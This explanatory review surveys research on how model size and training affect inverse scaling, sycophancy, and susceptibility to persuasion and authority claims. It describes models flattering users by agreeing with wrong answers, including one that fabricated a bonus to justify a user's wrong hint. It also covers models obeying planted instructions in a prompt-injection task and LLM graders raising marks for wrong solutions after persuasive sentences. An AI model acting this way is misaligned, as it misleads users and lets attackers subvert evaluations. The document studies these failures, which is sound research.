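Most of these tests came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. McKenzie and colleagues ran it in two rounds, received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no first or second prizes, largely because no entry convincingly showed that failing the task would have serious consequences in real use.

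Entrants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that an entry could not win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and the answers matched the key at least 98% of the time.

The organisers were looking for tasks on which larger models did worse, so the 11 winners don't show how common the problem is. Scale in this contest meant training computation as well as the number of parameters. When the organisers tested Anthropic models at different points in training, they found three tasks on which accuracy fell as training went on, even though the number of parameters stayed the same. Some of the decline attributed to model size may therefore come from longer training.

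### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes, based on what the winning tasks have in common. One is that a model may repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt. In the Memo Trap task, the model has to write a sentence that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. In one example, the sentence must end in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", but a model that has memorised the proverb gives a higher probability to "fonder". Accuracy on the task fell with scale in almost every model family, usually from above chance to below it.

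Models can also learn people's mistakes from their training text. In the Modus Tollens task, a model is told, for example, that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must then say whether it follows that John has no pet. The conclusion does follow, but people often get such arguments wrong, and larger models seem to have picked up the error. In most families, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer to every question was "yes", so a small model could have scored 100% by always answering "yes".

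In other tasks, models can mistake the question for an easier one. NeQA adds the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. For example, a question might ask what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models could not handle the format and guessed. Larger models could answer the ordinary question but ignored the "not", so they scored worse than chance. If this explanation is right, a still more capable model should notice the "not" and score higher.

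The last proposed cause is that correct examples can teach the wrong rule. In the Hindsight Neglect task, models judge whether someone was right to take a bet, after seeing ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The final question breaks this pattern. David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. Such a bet loses $46.70 on average (0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70), so David was wrong to take it. A model that learned from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome will answer that he was right. Small models guessed, while many larger ones learned this false rule and did worse than guessing.

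### Whether the prompt had too much influence or too little

These tasks measure more than one weakness. In Memo Trap, the model follows what it learned in training instead of the prompt, while in Hindsight Neglect the prompt leads it to a mistake it might not have made otherwise. The table sorts all 11 tasks by whether the misleading influence comes from the prompt.

| Task | Typical error of larger models | Influence of the prompt |
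|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Finishing the famous quotation | Too weak |
| Resisting Correction | Fixing a typo in a sentence they should copy exactly | Too weak |
| Redefine | Using a symbol's normal meaning after the prompt has changed it | Too weak |
| Prompt Injection | Obeying an instruction inside text they should only copy | Too strong |
| Hindsight Neglect | Learning a coincidence from the examples | Too strong |
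| Repetitive Algebra | Copying the answer to the latest example | Too strong |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continuing a pattern that the prompt says to break | Too strong |
| Into the Unknown | Choosing the option that repeats what the prompt already says | Too strong |
| NeQA | Overlooking "not" | Unclear |
| Sig Figs | Rounding to decimal places instead of significant figures | Unclear |
| Modus Tollens | Rejecting a valid argument | Unclear |

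Some of these placements are debatable. In Pattern Match Suppression, the instruction and the pattern are both in the prompt, and the model follows the pattern. NeQA could go in the first group, since the model ignores a word in the prompt. But only about half of the tasks clearly support the idea that larger models are easier to mislead through the prompt, and three suggest the opposite. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on both Memo Trap and Prompt Injection to strong priors from training, although an attacker who writes part of the prompt would have less influence over a larger model in Memo Trap and more in Prompt Injection.

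When the prompt in Redefine gave a symbol such as π a new meaning, larger PaLM models were worse at using it. This also seems to conflict with the flipped-label experiments, in which larger PaLM models were better at following labels that contradicted their prior knowledge. The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain the difference, since the flipped-label prompts contained 32 examples and Redefine gives a single instruction. A larger model may favor the usual meaning more strongly at first but move away from it faster as examples accumulate, which would fit a power law with both a higher intercept and a larger exponent.

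Prompt Injection is the most relevant task for security. The model has to copy or capitalise sentences, and the prompt warns it not to follow any instructions they contain. The last sentence is an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. As training computation increased, models first improved because they learned to copy, then got worse as they began to follow the planted instruction. Some of the large models that developers had further trained to follow instructions did worst. However, the score is based on the probability of the correct next words, so part of the decline could come from models becoming more confident in errors they were already making. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to persist in larger models. Su and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were worse at ignoring stray instructions, which suggests that the weakness did persist, in at least one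 family, until 2026.

Training models to follow instructions also made the decline steeper on Resisting Correction, which only requires the model to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistake. So the same kind of training seems to have made models worse at following this simple instruction, even though it made them too obedient on another task.

### Trends that turned upward

The contest tested models with up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column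 is for the largest model when it was given one worked example and reasoned step by step before answering.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
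| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 32.5 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 100.0 |

The remaining task, Prompt Injection, uses a different metric. The largest model did slightly better on it than the 62-billion-parameter model, but still much worse than the smallest.

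A task can show a U-shaped trend even if the largest model hasn't solved it. Without reasoning, PaLM 540B beat the 1-billion-parameter model on only three of the 11 tasks. But the smallest model is a poor baseline because Google trained it on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the first step in each row reflects both size and the amount of training. Among the three models with equal training data, moving from 8 to 540 billion parameters raised accuracy on six of the ten tasks in the table, lowered it on three and left it close to zero on one. These results make the case for inverse scaling much weaker than the contest results suggested.

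Wei, Kim and colleagues extend McKenzie and colleagues' explanation for NeQA to every task. They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can tell the two apart. They describe this as speculation and did not test it. It fits Hindsight Neglect well, since the largest model stopped judging bets by their outcomes. It fits Redefine less well, because accuracy on that task fell with each increase in model size.

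Small changes to the prompt mattered as much as size. Adding one solved example raised PaLM 540B from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 36.7% to 47.9% on Into the Unknown. Step-by-step reasoning brought larger gains on most tasks but lowered accuracy on Repetitive Algebra and Sig Figs. The researchers scored the reasoning runs on the text the model wrote and the other runs on the probabilities of fixed options, so the last column is not strictly comparable with the others.

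OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got nearly every question right on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown and Hindsight Neglect. Its results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed. On Memo Trap, one version of GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. Models fail Memo Trap by not following the prompt, so the clearest case of inverse scaling left in GPT-4 was one in which the prompt had too little influence. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4 and usually reason before they answer, which helped PaLM on Memo Trap. The 2022 and 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do.

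### Agreement with a user's opinions

Larger models also did worse in early tests of sycophancy. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large numbers of test questions, including some in which the user reveals an opinion. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) still cites the result as evidence that sycophancy can worsen with scale.

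Those tests used models of up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, repeated them on PaLM. The questions came from surveys of philosophers and language-technology researchers and from a political quiz, so they had no agreed right answer. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from PaLM 8B to 62B and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, the models did not favor the answers that matched it, so the rise was not just due to larger models sharing the user's views.

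This within-family comparison is fairly clean, but the cause of the trend is uncertain. Wei, Huang and colleagues mention in a footnote that larger models may simply be better at inferring which answer a user would favor, such as which option a self-described liberal would choose. In that case, the incapacity problem applies here too, because the small models could have been just as inclined to agree but worse at finding the answer to agree with.

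Training had a larger effect than either increase in size. Instruction tuning raised PaLM 8B's agreement with users by 26.0%, while making the model nearly eight times as large raised it by 19.8%. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that the training tasks contained nothing that would teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

They also wrote 2,500 plainly wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked instruction-trained models whether they agreed. When the prompt gave no user opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, models of every size tended to agree too, even the largest, which had rejected the sums before. The prompt also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so the test doesn't separate the effect of an opinion from that of claimed expertise.

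### A remedy that needed a large enough model

Wei, Huang and colleagues reduced sycophancy with a small amount of extra training. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims that were either true or false, such as "'this movie is great' expresses a positive sentiment", and added a made-up user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random. Because the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth, the model could only learn to answer correctly by ignoring it.

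This training works only if the model can already classify the statement correctly as true or false. Otherwise the user's opinion is the only information it has, and it learns to agree or disagree at random. The researchers therefore first tested each model on the statements without the user's opinion and removed those it got wrong. When they skipped this step, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically.

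After the training, agreement on the opinion questions fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. On the false sums, the larger models returned to nearly perfect accuracy whether or not the user agreed with the sum, although none of the training data involved mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse and agreed with every false sum. The researchers think it had passed the filter by guessing, so the remaining statements included many whose truth it did not know. Larger models were more sycophantic on the opinion questions before the extra training, but they were also easier to correct.

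The models still showed some sycophancy on opinion questions after the remedy. For the smallest model, the remedy lowered agreement with users by 8.8%, much less than the 26.0% that instruction training had added.

### Later comparisons

More recent studies mostly find that larger models resist wrong opinions better when the question has a factual answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* tested 14 open models from four developers on 42,000 questions. Larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters, with little change above that. In most families, larger models were also more likely to accept a correct suggestion after getting a question wrong, so they were not simply less likely to change their answers. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at finding the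 right answer when both their first answer and the user's suggestion were wrong.

Each model was scored on a different set of questions, but larger models also usually did better when De Marez and colleagues compared models on the same items. The Llama models in the newer study come from several releases with different training, but the three Ministral models (3, 8 and 14 billion parameters) come from one release.

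These results don't necessarily contradict those from PaLM. A larger model can recall more facts, so it has more grounds to reject a false claim. A political question has no correct answer to weigh against the user's opinion, and a better understanding of the user may only help the model agree. The wording of an opinion also matters. When the user wrote "we think" instead of "I think", as though the model shared the wrong opinion, average accuracy fell to 28%, which was 29 percentage points lower than when the user gave no opinion. The next most effective wording lowered it by 16 points.

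*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found an even steeper improvement with size. It tested small open models that can read images by having them score fantasy characters, and sycophancy had a correlation of −0.96 with the logarithm of model size. But the reported significance level implies that only six models were tested, and they came from more than one developer, so a few differences in training could have produced much of the pattern.

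For personal advice and moral judgements, the effect of size is less clear. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models eight versions of each situation. The facts stayed the same, but the user might sound confident, upset or eager for reassurance. The researchers labelled each reply as sycophantic or not, then calculated how often the replies to two versions of the same situation had different labels. For example, if two of the eight replies were sycophantic, 12 of the 28 pairs would differ, giving a score of 0.43.

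Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, had the lowest average score, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. Huang and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain the differences. A low score also doesn't prove independence, because a model scores 0 whether it sides with the user in all eight versions or in none.

A model's sycophancy can change substantially while its size stays fixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, at several stages of training. When users asked for advice, the model validated their feelings or actions in 36.9% of replies after the first stage and 18.9% after an intermediate stage. The figure rose to 80.9% after the model was trained to imitate good responses, and was 75.6% after a final stage based on preferences between responses. The first figure is less reliable than the rest because only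 31% of the early model's replies were usable. Even so, the jump from 18.9% to 80.9% shows that training can produce a bigger change than most of the effects researchers have attributed to size. The rate at which the model accepted the user's framing of a problem changed much less, from about 91% at the start to 95% at the end.

### Wrong hints on arithmetic problems

Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, seems to revive the idea that stronger models are more sycophantic. The study gave OpenAI models school-level maths problems along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. On the 100 problems with the longest solutions, GPT-5.1 gave the user's answer eight times and GPT-3.5 never did, even though GPT-3.5 got only 43% of the problems right, compared with 76% for GPT-5.1.

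Chang also used a set of 500 problems that were easier on average, and on these the trend reversed. The table shows how often each model gave the hinted answer. In the "correction loop", a second model checked each answer and could send it back for another try. The ranges cover three checking models.

| Problems and method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long problems, with an instruction to prefer its own result | 0% | not reported | 8.0% |
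| 500 easier problems, immediate answer | 68.0% | 44.0% | not reported |
| 500 easier problems, step-by-step reasoning | 87.0% | 54.5% | not reported |
| 500 easier problems, with an instruction to prefer its own result | not reported | not reported | 11.4% |
| 100 long problems, correction loop | 0% | 0–1.0% | 3.0–4.0% |
| 500 easier problems, correction loop | 24.4–32.0% | 0.2–1.2% | 0.2–0.4% |

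On the easier problems, GPT-5.1 followed 11.4% of the wrong hints, far fewer than GPT-3.5. That comparison favours GPT-5.1, because its prompt included an instruction to prefer its own verified result over a conflicting hint, and GPT-3.5's prompts on those problems did not. The correction loop is the only method Chang applied to all three models on both sets. It produced the same reversal, where GPT-5.1 followed the most hints on the long problems and GPT-3.5 followed by far the most on the easier ones.

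The loop results also have problems. Chang cites GPT-3.5's rate of 24–32% as evidence of how that model behaves on easier problems, but the rate comes from a system that uses two models and repeated attempts. Another table in the same paper lists GPT-3.5's rate with the loop as 0.0% on the same 500 problems, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also describes the checking model as working without the correct answer, but the prompt printed for that model includes the answer.

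Chang argues that following a wrong hint takes ability, because the model has to invent a reason for it. In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly calculated that three children had written 360 stories, but the user had suggested 396, so it made up a 10% bonus to reach that number. In Chang's view, GPT-3.5 loses track of long problems and cannot invent a reason like this.

Skill at making excuses may explain some cases, but a model doesn't need it to copy a number from the prompt. According to Chang, in its eight failures GPT-5.1 usually worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hinted answer anyway. An instruction to prefer its own result may also explain why GPT-3.5 followed none of the hints on the long problems. It did not receive that instruction in the runs where it followed 68% and 87% of the hints.

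Results on factual questions also point the other way. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, models switched from a correct answer to a suggested wrong one 10.9% of the time on the easiest science questions and 47.2% on the hardest, presumably because they had less confidence in their answers to harder questions. Long arithmetic problems are difficult in a different way from obscure facts, so GPT-3.5 could still be an exception, but Chang's data are too inconsistent to show that it is.

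Newer models can also score worse for reasons unrelated to hints. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 20% of invalid claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. In 92% of cases, GPT-5.2 answered that the matter depended on missing information rather than agreeing with the claim. The accuracy score alone would make GPT-5.2 look easier to mislead than the older model.

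## Arguments that change a model's stated beliefs or verdicts

An argument gives a model more reason to change its answer than a wrong hint or a user's opinion does. Researchers have asked models to grade solutions, answer factual questions and decide court cases, then tried to persuade them to change their answers. These tasks are harmless, so refusal training matters much less than it does for persuasively worded harmful requests. But the results are harder to interpret, because many experiments count both good arguments and flattery as persuasion.

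### Persuading a grader

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade text, so a grader that responds to persuasion can be cheated. *Can You Trick the Grader?* tested whether adding one persuasive sentence to a wrong solution could raise its mark. The researchers took up to 100 questions from each of six maths tests and had GPT-4o write plausible solutions containing deliberate errors. Fourteen models then marked each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a sentence that used one of seven persuasion techniques.

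| Technique | What the added sentence suggests |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The grader has given similar solutions high marks before |
| Majority | 93% of people agree with the solution |
| Flattery | The grader has the expertise to see the logic |
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and deserves a fair assessment in return |
| Pity | The writer did their best in difficult circumstances |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution |
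| Identity | A model built for logic would naturally agree |

The solution is equally wrong whichever sentence comes with it, so any systematic rise in the mark comes from wording alone.

The researchers tried seven techniques on each of six tests, making 42 combinations, and counted a success whenever the average mark rose. They concluded that size does not protect a grader, because the techniques succeeded more often against Llama 3.1 70B than against the 8B version, and more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o mini. The table gives the number of successes and the average change in mark over all 42 combinations, both calculated from the paper's results.

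| Grader | Combinations in which the mark rose | Average change in the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37 | +5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | −1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | +0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | −1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | −0.7% |

If the persuasive sentences had only random effects, about 21 of the 42 marks would rise. Slightly more than that rose for Llama 3.1 70B, and fewer rose for Llama 3.1 8B and both GPT models. For those three, persuasion lowered marks more often than it raised them. For example, both GPT models gave lower marks on all six tests when told that 93% of people agreed with the solution. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini is only three combinations out of 42.

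The Llama 3.1 result also depends on ignoring the marks that fell. A fair grader's marks should not move in either direction. Counting changes in both directions, the 8B model's marks moved by an average of 2.8% and the 70B model's by 1.2%, so the smaller model was more affected. By the same measure, GPT-4o (2.1%) was still more affected than GPT-4o mini (1.6%).

The 1B model was the most persuadable of the five. Two results on the smallest test, which had 40 questions, inflate the model's average rise in marks. The authority sentence raised its marks on that test by 52.9%, and the majority sentence raised them by 43.4%. Without these two results, the average rise is still about 3%.

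Persuasion worked better when the researchers combined techniques. With Qwen2.5 14B as the grader, the consistency sentence alone raised marks by 1.6% to 3.4%, while the consistency and identity sentences together raised them by 5.8% to 10.6%. Telling this grader to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make persuasion more effective, because the grader often used the persuasive sentence in its justification.

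### Arguing for false answers over several turns

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used full arguments instead of single sentences. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether statements were hateful. GPT-4o then wrote up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again separately and read the answer from the model's probabilities, so that a polite reply to the argument would not count as a change of belief.

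The table shows the resistance score, which is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model abandoned a correct answer within four messages.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |

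Llama 3.2 3B changed its answer almost every time, and 82.5% of those changes came after the first message. The 70B model resisted better, especially on general knowledge, but it comes from a later release and was trained differently.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the smaller model scored higher on average, with 49.3% against the larger model's 32.5%. Huang and colleagues argue that this comparison isolates the effect of size, but they also suggest that the larger model may have had more training to be agreeable, in which case size was not the only difference. Most of the gap comes from the hateful statements, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. The larger model did slightly better on general knowledge. The smaller model's advantage also depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating along with each answer, its score on the hateful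 statements fell from 61.1% to 4.9%.

A simple warning helped the larger models more. In a further test, the researchers told each model to keep correct answers despite persuasion, using questions on which that model had already given way at least once. Resistance rose from 33.1% to 59.5% for Qwen2.5 72B but only from 39.2% to 41.8% for the 7B model. It rose from 13.1% to 39.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 9.1% to 24.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. The questions differed between models, so the gains are easier to compare than the levels. The gains suggest that larger models' better understanding of their prompts can also make a defence more effective.

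### One advocate or two

The experiments so far gave the model arguments for only one side. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models act as judges and gave them arguments for both sides. They chose 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was clearly wrong. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups decided the cases.

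The advocates swapped sides at random, so a judge that ignored their arguments would let each win about half the time. If two advocates win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of *n* contests against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*

The figure is 0 when the advocates do equally well, 0.25 when one wins three-quarters of the contests, and 0.5 when one wins them all. The table's second column gives this figure for all pairs of advocates. The third shows how often the verdict changed when the two sides swapped order. For the last column, the judge first decided without any arguments, then decided again after reading arguments only for the side it had rejected.

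| Judge | Persuadability with two advocates | Verdict changed when order swapped | Verdict changed by one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 0.122 | 13.8% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 57.8% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.103 | 18.1% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.170 | 21.6% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.195 | 25.9% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.118 | 31.0% | 72% |

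With two advocates, GPT-5 nano changed its verdict more than half the time when the sides swapped places, about as often as if it had chosen at random. It seems to have been unable to tell the stronger argument from the weaker one, so neither advocate gained an advantage, and this made it look like the most independent of the 20 judges. When it heard only one side, it had nothing to compare and gave way 82% of the time.

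Overall, the larger models were much harder to sway with a one-sided argument. The Qwen3 models, the only pair in the table with published sizes, were an exception, since the 32B model was swayed more than the 8B model in both tests. The order reversed when the conversation also included the judge's earlier decision, with the 8B model changing its verdict 78% of the time and the 32B model 69%. Including the earlier decision also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 11% to 55%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this effect to sycophancy, because the new argument reads as a user's objection to what the model has just written.

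They also cite Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, for the claim that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. The paper supports the claim about reasoning models but rejects size as the main explanation. Zhao and colleagues studied agents that try to change one another's answers and compared the answers before and after. An agent resisted misleading information better when it reasoned before answering, and showing its reasoning made it more persuasive to others. Most of the tasks were structured questions with a single exchange, tested on selected model families, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the results may depend on how they worded the persuasion and extracted the answers.

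### Models that influence each other

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired models of different sizes. Seven open models judged whether texts were positive or negative, whether they were sarcastic, and whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes or no. Each model gave a label and an explanation. When two models disagreed, one of them (the listener) saw both labels and explanations and decided again. The influence score is 0 if the other model had no effect and 1 if the listener always switched.

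Most scores were above 0.5, so models often abandoned their first answer after one exchange. The size comparison paired Gemma 4B with 27B, Llama 8B with 70B and Qwen 7B with 72B. Larger models appeared more persuasive overall, but mainly because of cases in which a model was paired with a copy of itself. When the two sizes were paired with each other, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the larger ones at least as much as the reverse. Only the small Qwen model had little influence on its larger counterpart.

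Average scores varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10). A model could answer consistently and still be easily persuaded. Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, but its average score as a listener on that task was 0.89. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was far less consistent but scored only 0.28.

Small changes in the set-up could matter as much as the choice of model. With Qwen 72B as the listener to Llama 70B on the sarcasm task, Qwen's score was 0.13. When the researchers removed Qwen's earlier answer from the prompt, the score rose to 0.76. The same change left Llama's score as a listener at 0.53. All the models ran in a compressed form, which might also affect the results.

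### A peak at middle sizes

Susceptibility could also rise with size and then fall. Roy (2025) found this pattern in the Qwen 1.5 models in a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*. The models played people with assigned backgrounds and read arguments about propaganda statements. Roy asked about each belief in five ways before and after the argument, then measured the distance between the two sets of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed.

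Of the models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the 7B model shifted most, by an average distance of 0.14 when given arguments from a copy of itself. The 14B model shifted by only about 0.01. Making the persuading model larger had little effect. Roy suggests that middle-sized models understand an argument well enough to be swayed but lack the stable beliefs to resist it.

A simple calculation shows how this would produce a peak. Suppose that a model changes its answer only if it follows the argument and cannot find a reply. With invented numbers:

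| Model | Follows the argument | Cannot reply, if it follows | Changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Middle-sized | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Large | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Each ability improves steadily with model size, but the chance that a model is persuaded rises and then falls. Wei, Kim and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the U-shaped trends in the Inverse Scaling Prize.

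However, the evidence from Qwen 1.5 is thin. The distance measure ignores direction, so a model that moved away from the argument would also count as persuaded. Roy's other models also don't fit a pattern in which persuadability peaks at a particular size. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, was the most persuadable of the nine, while Llama 3.1 8B, close in size to the 7B Qwen model, was among the most resistant.

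The grading experiment covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, so it is another test of the effect of model size. The table shows the changes averaged over the six maths tests, again calculated from the paper's results.

| Grader | Combinations in which the mark rose, of 42 | All techniques | Consistency only | Authority only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1B | 32 | +2.6% | +3.7% | +8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25 | +1.3% | +8.5% | +5.4% |
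| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 | +3.1% | +7.9% | +3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40 | +1.5% | +2.4% | +1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30 | +1.1% | +4.0% | +0.9% |

Whether susceptibility peaks at a middle size depends on the measure. The number of successes was highest at 14B, while the average change was highest at 7B, with the 1B model close behind. The consistency sentence had the most effect at 3B and 7B, but the effect of the authority sentence shrank with each increase in model size. In the Llama family, the fewest attempts succeeded against the middle-sized 8B model.

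A small model may be swayed by the word "expert" without following an argument. The added sentences contain no mathematical argument, so Roy's explanation, that small models can look resistant because they miss the argument, may not apply to them. It should apply to the one-sided arguments in the other experiments, but GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.2 3B were among the easiest models to persuade in those. Small models that missed the argument looked resistant mainly when they had to choose between two sides. The main exception is Roy's 1.8B model, which barely shifted when given only one side, but it may have had trouble with the questions.

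### Good arguments and good wording

The grading experiment isolates the effect of wording, because the sentences add nothing to the mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, any move from a correct answer to a false one is a mistake, but the messages contain both invented evidence and rhetoric, so either could be responsible. Wording clearly played some part, because when GPT-4o rewrote the messages more politely, Llama 3.2 3B's resistance on general knowledge rose from 4.3% to 23.5%, and Qwen2.5 72B's on hateful statements rose from 19.6% to 43.1%. Roy's measure records how far a belief moved, but not whether the model had good reason to change it.

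The court cases have no agreed right answers, so Suttle and Lillis tested the role of content indirectly. They had a model argue against itself and gave only one advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed advocate won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Content therefore made some difference, but only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own.

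Human opinion was little help as a standard, because two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely more than chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate did, so the judges may have been responding to something the graduates did not value.

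Laustsen and colleagues swapped the labels and explanations of Llama 70B and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model saw its own reasoning attributed to the other. Both still gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20b had written, which suggests that the text mattered more than its apparent author. Because the tasks had correct labels, the researchers could also check whether changing an answer improved accuracy. Accuracy rose most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally fell on sentiment, the easiest. Small models gained more from seeing large models' answers than the reverse, so some of the small models' persuadability was useful.

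## Whether better learning from the prompt makes false authority claims more effective

An authority claim may give a model only a person's title, without the reasons it could check in an argument. If larger models give titles more weight because they learn more from their prompts, the many-shot results suggest that they could also be more easily misled by people who falsely claim to be experts or developers. Researchers have often measured the effect of authority claims, but seldom in several sizes of the same model. Most existing comparisons show that larger models resist false endorsements better.

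### Endorsements, credentials and commands

A user can make a false authority claim to try to get a model to believe something ("A doctor says the answer is B"), give help it might otherwise refuse ("I am a nurse and I need this information"), or obey an instruction ("This instruction comes from the developer").

These claims call for different responses. A doctor's opinion is evidence that might justify changing an uncertain answer. A nurse's need is a reason to help, but the model usually can't check it. A claim to be the developer should be easier to judge, because developers' instructions arrive in the system message, a separate part of the prompt where users can't add text.

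Models seem to distinguish expertise from rank. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on pairs of models. Describing one partner's credentials produced an asymmetry of 6%, which was not statistically significant. Naming one model the junior and stating whose judgement took precedence produced an asymmetry of 35% between copies of the same model. The paper's explanation is that credentials are information, while a stated rank works as an instruction, which models are trained to follow.

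*Belief in Authority* (2026) found nearly the opposite in group discussions. Roles such as judge or manager influenced other agents less than roles such as specialist did. With GPT-4o, the other agents followed an authority only when it took a definite position. The results may differ because the revised prompts in the paired experiments included an instruction to obey, which the title "judge" does not.

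*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined models' internal activity for the same distinction. (This Zeng is not the first author of the persuasion study.) Conflicts between system and user messages produced different patterns of activity from conflicts involving social cues such as authority or consensus. The models detected the system-user conflicts more strongly but consistently resolved only the social ones.

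There is the least evidence about claims of professional need. The persuasion experiments included appeals to authority, but these mostly cited someone else's endorsement rather than the user's own job. None of the studies discussed here measures how the effect of claiming a professional need varies with model size.

### Students, professors and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether an endorsement from someone more senior influences models more. They gave 11 open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine. After each question they added one line saying, without reasons, that a person with one of four levels of expertise thought a particular answer was right.

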